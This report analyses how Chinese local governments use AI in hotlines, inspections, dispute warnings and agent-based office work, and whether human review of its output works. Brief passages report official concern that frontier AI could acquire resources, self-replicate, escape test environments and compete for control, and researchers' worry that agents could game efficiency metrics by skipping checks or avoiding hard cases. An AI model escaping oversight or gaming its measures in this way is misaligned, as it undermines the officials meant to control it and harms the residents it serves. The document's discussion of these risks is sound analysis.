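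The more ordinary risks in the framework are closer to a hotline centre's work. Models produce false information, and their statistical methods cannot be completely reliable. When an algorithm is hard to explain, people struggle to correct its errors quickly or establish who is responsible. Agents with excessive permissions may take sensitive actions they should not, and an agent with errors in its stored memory may keep making bad decisions.

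Annex 2 is a framework for managing the risks of agents. According to a 2026 commentary in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, it requires each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human to approve its high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and clear up any processes still running. The commentary compares the scheme to personnel management, from hiring and delegation to approvals and departure.

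Human approval of high-risk operations comes closer to real review than anything in the October or May guidelines. The agent has to wait for a person before acting, whereas the May clause on final authority would also let an official correct a decision afterwards. How much this changes depends on which operations an office regards as high-risk. Deleting a case file or ordering a site to stop work would seem to qualify. Sending a complaint to the wrong department probably would not, though the delay could be serious for someone reporting a gas leak. An official who receives a hundred requests in a morning may also approve them without properly checking them.

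The framework is guidance without the force of law, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from the state broadcaster CCTV. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law says in the interview that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. OhmyNews reports that the framework could gain more force by being turned into national standards, then detailed rules for each industry, and finally companies' own practice.

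This system applies mainly to companies. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, and that government departments should concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a combination of self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators.

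In this division of labour, the government appears mostly as a supervisor of AI, although a street office that runs an agent is also a user. TC260 lists users among those with safety responsibilities and has a chapter of guidance for them. But the checks that Li describes apply to the company, and a regulator may inspect the supplier of a complaint-handling agent without ever visiting the office where clerks approve its actions.

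### Frontier models or daily administration

Observers disagree about what China's leaders mean by keeping AI under human control. The leaders may be concerned that frontier models, the most capable systems, could escape their developers' restrictions. Or they may be concerned that companies and officials who use AI in everyday work will stop checking its output.

A Reuters report in The Standard (2026) supplies most of the evidence for the frontier reading. In the first version of the framework, published in 2024, TC260 said future AI might obtain resources by itself, replicate and compete with humans for control. A year later it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website linked the principle of preventing loss of control to threats to human survival. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator,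 called for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, is interested in such statements for the same reason. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes one that calls for humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Two contributors to DigiChina's forum also link Xi's speech to advanced models. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" change of posture as Chinese models approach the frontier. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more pre-release testing and stricter rules on what AI companies can release.

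The administrative reading rests more on what Chinese agencies have put into their guidelines. Geopolitechs observes that the agent guidelines are mostly about industrial deployment, social governance and limits on behaviour, and that catastrophic risk is not central to them. It adds that many Chinese experts regard runaway agents as unrealistic because people can still restrict an agent's computing power, spending and permissions or shut it down. Lu also notes that China currently emphasises the safety of applications and imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

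The frontier reading fits Xi's speech better, because the speech refers to loss of control and was given to an international audience. The October guidelines, which predate the speech by nine months, are plainly about daily administration. Framework 3.0 covers both, and some of its measures serve both purposes. For example, narrow permissions and human approval can restrain a dangerous agent and also stop a badly configured one from closing the wrong complaint.

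The difference matters for local government because the remedies are mostly not the same. Testing before release and a working stop button may contain a powerful model, but they do little to help a clerk who has thirty seconds to compare a draft with a recorded call. Xi's words are therefore weak evidence that Beijing wants closer human review in local offices. The duty to keep models in a supportive role is better evidence, and it comes from two agencies that had already asked for it in 2025.

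### The two instructions compared

The table compares the State Council's order to expand AI with the October and May guidelines, covering only the guidelines' provisions on control. It leaves out Framework 3.0, which is voluntary.

| | AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | Large-model guidelines, October 2025 | Agent guidelines, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Adoption above 70%, then above 90% | None | None |
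| Deadline | 2027 and 2030 | None | None |
| Named inspector | None; the planning commission coordinates | None; departments audit their own logs | Cyberspace and sector regulators, for agents in sensitive sectors |
| Penalty | None | None of their own | Recalls of products and sanctions through credit ratings; none for officials who fail to review |
| Public report | None required | None required | Reports on how mature agents are; none on human control |

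The centre sets a number and a deadline only for expanding AI use, and the number is vague. A governor who wanted a target for supportive positioning would have to invent one, such as the share of recommendations that officials reject or correct. That target would be risky because staff could meet it by changing good drafts. Occasional audits of past decisions might reveal more, but they would take time and skilled people.

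On paper, inspection and penalties are, if anything, slightly stronger for control than for adoption. The agent guidelines give regulators a role and allow for recalls, and departments that offer AI services to the public must also follow the national rules on generative AI, which involve filing and safety assessments. The State Council sets no penalty for missing the adoption target and asks for tolerance of failed trials. These central texts therefore contain no penalties for slow adoption or rewards for carelessness. If local officials still put expansion first, much of the explanation must lie in how their superiors score and promote them.

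The requirements for human control may soon gain some legal force. The Standard reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the drafters adopt the framework's rule on high-risk operations, suppliers may have to build a human approval step into the agents they sell to cities. Cities would still have to decide who gives approval and how many approvals one person can handle in a day.

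## What local governments have deployed and where people remain in the process

Central guidelines largely leave each office to decide where a person checks an AI system's output. Local practice varies across hotlines, inspections, dispute warnings and office work, and often between steps of the same job. Most of the evidence comes from officials and suppliers, who have reasons to describe their systems favourably. Some comes from tenders, which show what a city wants to buy but not what its staff use.

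### Sorting and dispatching 12345 requests

More than 1,700 operators work on Beijing's hotline, according to GlobeNewswire's *2026 Beijing Forum on Swift Response to Public Complaints* (2026), a press release from October. Software transcribes the call as the caller speaks, so the operator doesn't have to type the name, address and telephone number. It then picks out keywords and locations and suggests a department. The Independent News' *From citizens' calls to city action*, a rather promotional account, says operators still dispatch the request, so they can correct both the text and the suggestion first. On the city's Jingtong app, AI collects the complaint and generates the ticket itself. The resident may then be the first person able to spot a mistake, and the press release does not mention a staff check before the ticket moves on.

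Shanghai has introduced ticket-writing software gradually, from four operators' seats in 2024 to a planned 80 in 2025, according to the hotline's 2026 tender for data analysis and large models. The city now wants model services for 400 seats. The tender quotes Zhu Zhongming, a Party official who visited the hotline and told staff to dispatch accurately and keep manual review. However, none of the 319 items on the procurement list explicitly measures how often operators correct a draft.

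A government hotline in Liaoning, a north-eastern province, uses DeepSeek, a large model from a Chinese company of the same name, to help assign complaints to departments. When a complaint involves several departments, someone must decide which one takes the lead. Ma (2025), in *City officials looking for DeepSeek help*, quotes Zhang Shijia, the head of the hotline's technical department, who puts the accuracy of manual assignment at about 85% and accuracy with DeepSeek at over 95%.

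By raising accuracy from 85% to 95%, the software would cut wrong assignments from 1,500 to 500 per 10,000 such requests, a large improvement if the figures are right. Zhang does not explain how the hotline measured accuracy. If it compared the model's assignments with past ones, it may have counted repeated old mistakes as correct.

Operators have the first chance to find the remaining 500 errors, but they would have to read 19 correct suggestions for every wrong one. Checking all 10,000 suggestions at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours. If operators catch half the errors, 250 requests still go to the wrong department, and if they catch one in ten, 450 do.

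The receiving department has the next chance to catch a misrouted ticket. It has a good reason to send the ticket back, because superiors score it on the requests it resolves. If it instead closes the ticket with a polite reply, only the resident is likely to notice.

Shanghai also wants to automate part of this second check. In the tender, it requests models that judge who is at fault when a department returns a ticket, to make the process fairer and reduce human intervention. It also requests software that automatically archives invalid or abusive messages. When a department returns a ticket, at least two offices know about the problem, but a genuine complaint that the software mistakes for abuse may never reach an official.

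Even better software cannot assign a complaint correctly if nobody has decided which department is responsible for it. In July 2026, China City News reported that the hotline in Otog Front Banner, a county-level area in Inner Mongolia, had problems including unclear departmental responsibilities, imprecise dispatch, repeated transfers and departments evading responsibility. In Shanghai, a city leader wants the office that defines departments' duties to study cases where responsibility is unclear.

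In at least one urgent case, the hotline in Changde, a city in Hunan province, phoned the county government as well as sending a ticket through the automatic system. A resident had reported during the Spring Festival that gas pressure had dropped and the family could not cook or heat their home. The county government had the details within three minutes. Repair crews restored the supply to about 200 households the next morning, according to China City News. The call gave a second person the chance to ask questions about the report.

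Hangzhou has an online assistant that answers questions first, with staff as a fallback. Zheng (2026) reports that the city launched it in April 2025 on a local newspaper group's app, and that it received 62,314 questions that year and answered 59,370. That is less than 1% of the roughly 8.63 million requests the city's hotline handled in 2024. The assistant's reported accuracy is 95.2%, but this may only be the share of questions it answered, which is also about 95%, rather than the share it answered correctly.

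The assistant also identifies complaints that need a person. When a public bicycle station broke down in November 2025, the assistant classed the complaint as needing staff on site and sent it straight to the bicycle company. The company found a power fault and had the station working by the next day. If the assistant had treated the complaint as a simple enquiry, the resident might have had to insist on reaching a person.

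Huaibei, in Anhui province, instead began removing the hotline's recorded menu in 2023 so that callers reach an operator first. People's Daily reports that the average wait fell from 22 seconds to five, and monthly calls rose from about 24,000 in January to 29,000 in March. The city then increased its staff of operators from 57 to 68. Huaibei's experience suggests that hiring people can also make a hotline faster, although the old menu was not AI.

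AI may also check hotline operators' work. A Guangdong supplier of hotline software claims that its agent inspects every call, up from the fewer than 5% that human inspectors sampled, and frees 90% of the inspectors' time for other work. The claim appears in one of 32 cases supplied by the governments and companies involved for a December 2025 report on government agents from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and Peking University. Checking every call could catch wrong advice that a small sample would miss, but the supplier does not describe how an operator can challenge a bad score.

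### Inspection by camera, drone and sensor

Automated inspection usually ends with an alert to a person. In Dapeng, a coastal district of Shenzhen, solar-powered cameras monitor undeveloped beaches for tents and open fires. The system alerts staff at the local command centre through the government's messaging app, and they respond. Bus dispatchers receive similar alerts when a stop becomes crowded, and officials monitoring leisure boats receive them when one sails at night.

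A false alarm may send someone to the beach unnecessarily. A missed fire is harder to correct because there is no alert to check, so staff must learn of it from a patrol or a passer-by. Dapeng also presents fewer patrols as a benefit, with automated monitoring at bus stops saving nearly 30 staff visits each working week. This is sensible if the cameras are reliable, but it also means fewer staff are present to notice if they are not.

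Dapeng's cameras also record electric-bike riders who go without helmets or jump red lights. The district uses the results to decide where to send patrols, so a mistaken recording need not lead to a penalty. If officials issued fines directly from the recordings, riders would need a way to see and challenge the evidence. The district also uses cameras at public service counters to check for staff playing with their phones.

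The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial district, automates more of the work between an alert and a penalty. Its enforcement bureau feeds leads from cameras and other sources into a case-handling agent whose 11 specialised parts analyse evidence, assess leads, help determine penalties and draft documents. The bureau reports that assessing a lead used to take three hours on average and now takes five seconds.

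An officer cannot read a case file in five seconds, so any careful check must come later. By then the software has selected the relevant evidence and may have drafted the document that the officer is supposed to judge. The bureau calls this a division of labour between people and machines and says its main purpose is not to replace staff. In its account, the bureau does not say who approves the assessment or how an officer would reopen it.

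The bureau also credits its system with 199 leads on environmental violations and 556 reminders and warnings, which it believes stopped many potential violations early. Complaints about street vendors fell by 40%, and monthly inspections of important businesses fell by 54%. Businesses may well prefer a warning to a fine, and fewer inspections save them time. But the bureau does not report how many alerts were false or how many violations the system missed.

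CAICT and Peking University foresee agents taking over more of the process. An agent would direct drones and sensors, analyse their readings and judge how serious an anomaly is. If necessary, it would check another monitoring point before recommending action to the responsible department. It would then follow the case until the department had dealt with it. The agent would also do the first review of its own findings, and officials might not be involved until they receive its recommendation.

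Chongqing uses AI to judge both incidents and the officials who handle them. One agent sorts incidents into categories, and a second grades their seriousness using the city's rules and information about crowds, the weather and nearby schools or hospitals. The second agent also lists the rules and facts behind each grade, which an official can check.

A third agent checks the records of completed cases for replies that do not address the complaint or work that officials have left unfinished. Talkweb, the supplier, claims that average processing time and the rate of repeated complaints both fell by 40%. This kind of scoring could make it harder to close a complaint with an empty reply. But it also requires officials to supervise a system that assesses their own work, and they may hesitate to overrule an incident's grade if they expect a related system to mark them down for it.

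### Early warning of disputes and unrest

A warning about a possible dispute is harder to check than a fire alert on a beach, which someone can usually verify by going there. The dispute has not happened yet, and the people involved may never learn that the system flagged them.

The most detailed procurement evidence is from Shanghai. In its tender, the city's hotline seeks updates to two models, one that recognises threats by callers (扬言) and one that recognises anonymous calls. It also seeks software to find repeated complaints and complaints that many people share. Analysts would report on frequent callers four times a year and on public opinion every day. The request for updates suggests that a threat-detection model already exists but gives no evidence of how well it works. Shine's *Artificial intelligence boost for public service hotline* reported that the hotline planned to add automatic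 alarms in 2021.

Many of these tools have ordinary uses. Hotline staff should find out quickly when 40 people report the same smell of gas, and the tender also covers gas safety, electric bikes and typhoons. But one city leader describes the hotline as a good sensor for dealing with extreme incidents. The software that groups reports of a gas leak could also group complaints from homeowners who are planning a protest.

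Other cities describe systems already in use. Hangzhou combines hotline requests, media reports and residents' suggestions, and uses large models to help produce regular trend reports for Party and government leaders. The reports are meant to identify regional or seasonal tensions that could cause trouble. Officials can use them to send help or change a policy. But a leader who reads only the summary will find it hard to tell whether the model has misunderstood the complaints behind it.

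Li Rongwei, a Party official in Shaoyang, Hunan province, told China City News in June 2026 that hotline data show the streets and housing compounds where disputes are concentrated. Li also said that complaints from communities in a pilot scheme had fallen steeply. This may be because officials are solving problems earlier or because residents are less willing to complain. Li's account does not separate the effect of AI from that of the extra staff and resources the city sent to these areas.

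Published examples of police using large models are more modest. Officers at a station in Nanchang used DeepSeek to look up the law while helping a family settle a housing dispute, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek*, an analysis of the model's role in social governance. Police in Chengdu connected the model to their data centres, but the announcement gives little detail about how officers use it. Neither example shows AI predicting unrest, and none of the cities reports testing whether its warnings were correct.

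The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University suggests that many local governments are using these models to intensify surveillance. In a note to its translation of CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), the center acknowledges that the models in the report could improve public services, but points out that many of the governments focus on detecting and suppressing disturbances early. Its inference about surveillance is reasonable given those aims, but it is not evidence of how accurate or widely used the models are.

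Soon Kueh explains in *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability* how help and surveillance can go together. Officials welcome complaints about potholes and similar problems because fixing them early prevents larger grievances. But they may try to silence people whose complaints threaten powerful officials or public order, since their own evaluations depend heavily on stability. Officials could therefore respond to the same warning by sending a resident a mediator or the police.

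Human review is especially important here because real threats are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 callers pose a serious danger. A model that identifies nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 109 warnings, about 100 of them for harmless people. An official who listens to the calls could clear most of those people, but may hesitate if superiors punish a missed threat more severely than an unnecessary visit.

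CAICT and Peking University warn that models may learn discrimination from past data, which they consider particularly dangerous in public-security enforcement. Such bias can affect far more people than one prejudiced official could. It is also hard to notice, and residents cannot ask anyone to correct labels they do not know about.

### Office work by AI agents

In March 2026, Zhang Jiahao of the state news service ECNS reported that several local governments were deploying AI agents based on the OpenClaw software framework. Yixing, in Jiangsu province, uses one to handle paperwork, coordinate between departments and analyse public feedback. In Shaoxing, Zhejiang province, an agent helps officials analyse documents, check compliance and plan their work. Huizhou, in Guangdong, introduced an assistant that directs residents to the right online service. Some authorities had already warned about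 the security of such systems.

Zhang does not say how many officials use the agents, how many tasks the agents complete, or which actions need approval. When an agent analyses a document, an official can read the result before acting on it. Officials' control is harder to assess when agents coordinate between departments, because an agent might draft a message for an official to send or send the message itself. In the second case, the official can only correct it afterwards.

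CAICT and Peking University define government AI agents as systems that can decide independently, unlike ordinary large-model applications, which mainly make suggestions. Within authorised limits, an agent could check an applicant's documents and start the approval process by itself. The researchers expect some agents to become "virtual civil servants" that complete complex tasks in a particular field.

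This is hard to reconcile with the October 2025 rule of supportive positioning. The researchers' own recommendations are closer to the rule. The researchers want humans to have final responsibility and the law to treat agents only as auxiliary tools in administrative decisions. But they would let agents handle some routine matters entirely, while people take on complex cases and work with agents on critical ones. AI would still be an assistant to the government as a whole, though it might handle a particular routine case without anyone assisting or supervising it.

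The researchers argue that agents will work so quickly and handle so many cases that manual review of everything they do will no longer be practical. An agent instructed to maximise efficiency or satisfaction might improve its measured results by shortening necessary checks, examining documents less strictly or avoiding difficult cases, all of which would make the service worse.

They recommend mandatory human review of high-risk cases, supported by cross-checks between models. They also want superiors to score officials on the quality of their reviews as well as their efficiency, so that officials do not approve results without thinking. Without these measures, an official with final responsibility could be blamed for thousands of decisions that nobody had time to examine.

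People are involved at different stages in existing systems. In Guangxi, software checks applications against official records and generates a preliminary opinion to help staff review them. In Shanghai's Yangpu district, the government office of the Daqiao subdistrict (街道) uses an AI agent to match residents' records with welfare policies and contact those who seem to qualify, who then confirm that they want the benefit.

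The Daqiao office reports that its annual check of allowances for very old residents used to take two or three weeks of calls and visits and now takes a few days. The service is useful, especially for people who would not have known to apply. A resident can decline a mistaken offer, but someone the agent overlooks receives no message to correct. Community workers might still find that person if they spend the time saved visiting residents.

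Sometimes a person remains in the process only because two computer systems cannot communicate. Many governments keep their internal networks physically separate from the internet. An agent on a public website may correctly interpret a question about household registration but have no access to the record, so a clerk has to step in. The clerk may notice an error, but this safeguard is accidental, and a department that wants faster service has a strong incentive to remove it. Hubei's social insurance centre, which also uses agents to review some claims, already has software that imitates a clerk's actions to get around missing data connections.

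### How much is in use and how much is for show

The number of systems in use is uncertain because the available figures measure different things. In December 2023, CAICT found at least 56 suppliers with large-model products in Chinese government and described their use as still exploratory. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reports that by early March 2025, the technology think tank Zhiding had counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released its R1 model only that January.

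The 72 governments in Zhiding's count are about a fifth of the 364 at prefecture level or above, if all 72 are at those levels. Very different projects count equally in the total. Guiyang used DeepSeek for a chatbot, its hotline and emergency dispatch, while Beijing's city government began with an assistant for businesses. The figure is well over a year old, and there seems to be no newer count of the same kind.

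Later assessments suggest use has spread unevenly. In December 2025, CAICT and Peking University described government AI agents as at an early stage, with many scattered experiments and little large-scale use. In June 2026, Zhang Xiaojin of Tsinghua University told Zheng that hotlines now cover nearly all cities at prefecture level and above. Some of the leading cities use digital tools extensively, but Zhang believes many hotlines still do little more than answer calls and forward requests.

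Official documents can also show AI use, whether or not a government announces it, because AI-generated text can leave traces. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) collected 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources. It compared documents from 2021, before large models were in common use, with others from 2024 to April 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, divided each document into sections and estimated the share of the document's text that AI had written.

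The estimates were close to zero in 2021. By 2026, the average was 7% for the six Chinese sources (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%) and 5% for the American ones (1% to 11%). These intervals overlap, so the study does not show that China uses more AI. The higher Chinese figures included 13% for the Cyberspace Administration of China and 11% for the science ministry. These percentages are the average share of text that the detector flagged, not the share of officials who use AI.

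The study provides little direct evidence about local government because all six Chinese sources are central or military. Atkinson and O'Bryan caution that detectors can make mistakes, that editing can hide AI text, and that Pangram has had few independent tests in Chinese. Pangram helped fund the research. One of the regulator's documents that the detector flagged in full was a commentary praising a new policy, which is weaker evidence of AI in policymaking than a flagged regulation would be. The detector's results also don't show whether an official carefully checked a draft before publishing it. Researchers could apply the method to local notices and compare the results with what cities claim.

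The Jamestown Foundation describes some local use of DeepSeek as attention-seeking and possibly more symbolic than substantive. It cites a county Party secretary in Guangxi who ordered officials to download the model, and a district official in Shaanxi who called AI adoption mandatory. Officials can download an app to obey a superior without changing how they work.

Usage figures also suggest that some systems do less than their descriptions imply. Guizhou's provincial assistant was included in a collection of leading government AI agents, but it was working mainly as an enquiry service. By the time of the December 2025 report, it had answered more than 1.3 million questions, while people had completed only about 700 applications through the chat, or roughly five for every 10,000 questions. The assistant could still be useful, since many users may only have wanted information.

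Shanghai's ticket-writing software appears to be more than a display. The city tried it at four seats before extending it, and is now seeking to buy model services for hundreds more seats. Camera alerts in Dapeng also go to specific recipients for specific tasks. The evidence of practical use is much weaker for systems that predict unrest and agents that make decisions alone, although tenders and official plans show that local governments want more of both.

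Software that is usually right and saves staff a lot of work poses a greater risk to human control than a system that exists mainly for show, which officials seldom rely on. A hotline operator who has seen hundreds of good suggestions has good reason to trust the next one, and may be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

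## Whether human review works in practice

Futian, a district in central Shenzhen, has one of the clearest local rules on who must check an AI system's output. In September 2024 the district government issued interim measures on AI systems that assist government work. According to *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況*, a factsheet by the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat (2025) for legislators about to visit Shenzhen, a system's output takes effect only after a named official, the system's guardian, confirms it. The measures treat the system as only a tool, which may not make decisions independently.

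### Futian's 70 AI employees

In February 2025 the district connected its government model to DeepSeek and introduced 70 "AI employees". Li Xiaoming, a data official in Futian, explained that each employee is an account and that a department usually has one or two (Xinhua and Red Star News, 2025, *几分钟取代几小时*). The 70 accounts were spread across 35 government units and covered 240 tasks, an average of three to four each. The tasks included drafting documents, sorting residents' requests, emergency management and attracting investment.

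The measures define a "government-assisting intelligent robot" as a system that has some features of a personality and can perceive, decide and interact with partial or full autonomy. This seems to contradict the ban on independent decisions. The two provisions are compatible if the software may reach a conclusion by itself but the conclusion has no official effect until the guardian confirms it.

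The department that uses a system appoints its guardian, who guides its operation and is responsible if something goes wrong, according to Xinhua's *“AI数智员工”将带来哪些变革？* (2025). Li says the district wanted to stop people from shifting responsibility when AI is involved. Gao Zeng, deputy head of Futian's data bureau, told China Daily (2025) that training data may also lead AI to produce biased results. Naming someone responsible is easy, but finding bias requires the guardian to compare many cases, because a single biased recommendation may seem reasonable.

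The Futian human resources bureau gave more detail in its replies to public comments on what appears to be an earlier draft, which called the systems "robot employees". One resident worried that they might get out of control and cause losses or injuries. The bureau replied that the draft limited what a system could do and provided for monitoring for abnormal behaviour and emergency procedures, such as stopping the service or switching it to a safe mode. Departments and guardians had duties on data security and emergency response.

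Another resident asked whether robots would make public services worse. The draft required the department to assess each system's service quality and results regularly, and to use the assessment to decide whether to keep it. This gives a department grounds to withdraw a bad system, which few of the scenario lists and action plans do, although the department would be assessing a system it had chosen to use.

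None of these accounts mentions a minimum review time, a limit on how many outputs one guardian may confirm, or a duty to record corrections. The guardian rule is therefore much clearer about who must approve an output than about what the guardian must do before approving it.

### Time, information and the power to refuse

One labour case shows what review can involve. A Mr Hu, who had broken his leg at work, took a dispute over his injury benefits to Futian's labour arbitration office. Staff uploaded the hearing record, the assessment of his capacity to work and the official finding that his injury was work-related. The AI system found the relevant rules and extracted key facts, including the amount of compensation. Staff then checked and adjusted this information, arranged the layout and generated the ruling. Xinhua reports that the whole process took no more than four minutes, compared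 with more than four hours for a document prepared entirely manually.

Four minutes is very little time to check a contested case from the beginning. Someone who reads 400 Chinese characters a minute would get through only 1,600. But the arbitrator may already know the case from the hearing, and most of the four hours went on copying, pasting, searching and typing. The software could save nearly all of that time without reducing the time spent thinking about the case. Xinhua does not report how long staff spent comparing the compensation figure with the evidence in Mr Hu's case, so it is unclear whether the software did so there.

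Sorting residents' requests leaves less time for human review. Li told Red Star News that the system assigns a request to the responsible department in about a second, so that staff can do more important work. Assignment would take longer if a guardian had to confirm each one first. If requests go out immediately, the district must either consider separate confirmation unnecessary or rely on approval of the system as a whole. Either arrangement could be sensible for routine complaints, but approval of the whole system does not appear to be what the rule requires.

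The information a guardian sees on screen matters as much as the time they have to review it. A guardian who sees only the software's summary can mostly check whether it is consistent with itself, and would usually need the original documents to notice that something was left out.

The AI system at Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court deals with part of this problem by having the judge decide earlier. It points out doubtful matters for the judge to resolve, then helps draft the judgment from the result the judge has chosen. The Legislative Council Secretariat reports that judges must still review, change and decide matters at every stage, and that the system records corrections. Judges can therefore compare the draft with a decision they have already reached, while a guardian who begins with the software's recommendation may never form a separate opinion.

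By March 2025 the court's system had helped read files in 170,000 cases and draft 160,000 documents. The Secretariat also reports that the average case closed 38 days sooner and the appeal rate fell by 24%. The lower appeal rate may reflect better judgments, better mediation or a different mix of cases, and the factsheet does not separate these effects.

A Futian guardian has the formal power to refuse, since nothing takes effect without confirmation. Using that power may be harder, because the guardian's own department chose the system and a refusal may delay colleagues waiting for the document. The bureau described emergency stops in its replies but did not make clear whether a guardian may order one without asking a superior.

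Gao has said that the guardian is held accountable if any issues arise, according to Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China’s Cities Roll Out ‘AI Public Servants’*. Neither this article nor the other accounts of Futian's system describe a guardian rejecting an output or being punished for approving a bad one. This is weak evidence that the rule has failed, because most of the reports appeared within weeks of the launch and a department could discipline someone without announcing it. Still, in these accounts the district has publicised how much faster it handles documents but not how many outputs guardians have rejected.

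Staff had doubts about responsibility from the start. Five months into the guardian rule, one grassroots worker pointed out to Xinhua that AI still hallucinates and asked how anyone would establish liability when something went wrong.

In *政府自动化决策责任认定的法理逻辑与限度廓清*, Su Wen (2024) finds that the law on automated government decisions is also unclear, with uncertain standards for responsibility, difficulty in identifying who is responsible, and confused rules on compensation. Su proposes looking at who actually took part in a decision. On that principle, a reviewer who had time to read a file and ignored it would seem more responsible than one who was given a thousand approvals to click through. The official who assigned those approvals, or the company that hid the relevant facts, might then share the responsibility.

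### The agent-based second version

Futian released version 2.0 of its AI employees on 6 March 2026. It is based on DinTal Claw, software that China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes as a localised version of the agent framework OpenClaw. The new agents can break a task into steps, schedule them, make decisions and correct their own mistakes. They can also work on several tasks at once and store what they learn, according to *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* (Wei, 2026).

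In the published examples, there is still a person at the end of the process. When a business applies to change a hygiene licence, an AI agent downloads and checks seven documents, then writes a report for staff with a recommended conclusion. This first check used to take staff up to a working day, and the agent does it in minutes. China Daily describes the agent's opinion as a reference for staff, which fits both the guardian rule and the central requirement that AI should only assist.

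In another example, an official asks the agent to analyze complaints about cosmetic medical treatments. It sorts thousands of complaints, identifies causes and weak procedures, compares practices in major cities and recommends improvements. This used to take two weeks to a month. An official can easily reject a recommendation that sounds impractical, but would have trouble noticing if the agent had misclassified 200 complaints.

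An agent that corrects its own mistakes, such as a wrong date, saves the guardian some work. But if it fixes 50 mistakes while preparing a report, the guardian may think it more reliable than it is, unless the system shows the failed attempts. The supplier says DinTal Claw is easier to control and audit because it has only nine basic tools. A complete record of the agent's actions would help an investigator, but a guardian with a queue of applications is unlikely to read it.

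Neither China Daily nor Wei mentions guardians when describing the second version. The 2024 measures already cover fully autonomous systems, so the omission does not mean that the district has dropped the guardian rule. Futian officials told Wei that they would monitor the agents and expand their use once they had validated metrics for reliability and compliance. If those metrics included the share of reports that staff correct, the district would have its first public evidence on whether guardians do more than confirm the reports.

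### The arithmetic of review

The number of cases determines whether a guardian can realistically check them. Suppose that comparing a licence report with its seven documents takes ten minutes. One person could properly check 42 reports in seven hours. If an agent produced a report every two minutes, it would finish 210 in the same time, enough work for five reviewers. One guardian could easily check a district's hygiene licence changes if there were only a handful a day, but residents' complaints may be too numerous for one person to check.

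Sampling can help when there are too many cases to read. Checking the labels on 3,000 complaints at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours, while checking 100 at random would take 50 minutes. If the agent had mislabelled one complaint in ten, most samples of 100 would contain between four and 16 errors. That is enough to warn an official that the analysis is unreliable, but it doesn't help people whose mislabelled complaints fall outside the sample.

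Social insurance in Guangdong provides a larger example. Figures attributed to a report by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, credit AI-assisted systems there with reviewing over 7 million cases and saving over 640,000 staff hours. The totals are second-hand and unconfirmed. Taken at face value, they imply a saving of about 5.5 minutes a case:

640,000 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 7,000,000 cases ≈ 5.5 minutes per case

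At 2,000 working hours a year, the total equals a year's work by 320 people. The 5.5 minutes is the time an official saves on each case, not the time still spent on it. The time left for scrutiny depends on how long a case took before, as these hypothetical starting points show.

| Staff time per case before AI | Time left after saving 5.5 minutes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 92% |
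| 10 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 55% |
| 30 minutes | 24.5 minutes | 18% |

An official with 24.5 minutes can still examine a difficult pension claim, but one with 30 seconds can do little more than look at the recommendation. The time saved may also vary widely between cases. The average saving would again be 5.5 minutes if staff stopped handling a quarter of the cases, saving 22 minutes on each, and spent as long as before on the rest.

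None of this shows that review in Guangdong is poor. Staff may previously have spent some of the saved time typing and looking up records, and officials may have used it to examine suspicious claims more closely. An outsider judging the quality of review would need to know how long staff now spend on each case, what share of cases get no human check, and how many errors auditors later find.

Wenzhou, the Zhejiang city that set up an AI bureau in 2025, has an even faster system in its Ouhai district. The platform checks a government contract in seven seconds on average, according to China News Service's *デジタル技術で中国の法治サービスがより身近に*. A person reading 400 characters a minute would get through about 47 in that time.

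The seven seconds are the time the software takes, so a lawyer may still spend an hour on the contract afterwards. China News Service does not describe what happens next. The platform adds a check if a lawyer still reads the whole contract after it marks the risky clauses. But if the lawyer reads only the marked clauses, the platform has replaced part of the lawyer's review, and a risky clause it misses may end up in the signed contract.

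Elsewhere in Zhejiang, AI checks the documents in applications for certificates of no criminal record and residence permit renewals, with staff available for complex cases. This is a reasonable way to save applicants time on routine documents, provided that the system correctly identifies complex cases.

China News Service also cites a 2025 survey of 1,336 people in which 95.7% were satisfied with the improvements AI had made to government services. Some respondents worried about leaked data and AI-generated evidence. People can judge whether a service was quick and convenient, but they usually cannot tell whether an official checked the result, particularly when it was in their favour.

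### Do officials trust AI too much?

Even an official with enough time to review a machine's advice may not review it well. People sometimes follow such advice despite signs that it is wrong, which researchers call "automation bias". They can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The two mistakes need different remedies, since urging officials to be more sceptical would only make the second one worse.

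*算法行政* (Liu Te, Zheng Yueping and Cao Mengbing, 2024), a Chinese review of research on algorithms in public administration, lists dependence on technology among the risks, along with opacity, bias and weak accountability. The list does not show how often Chinese civil servants accept bad recommendations. The experiments below provide only indirect evidence of this, because they did not test Chinese officials.

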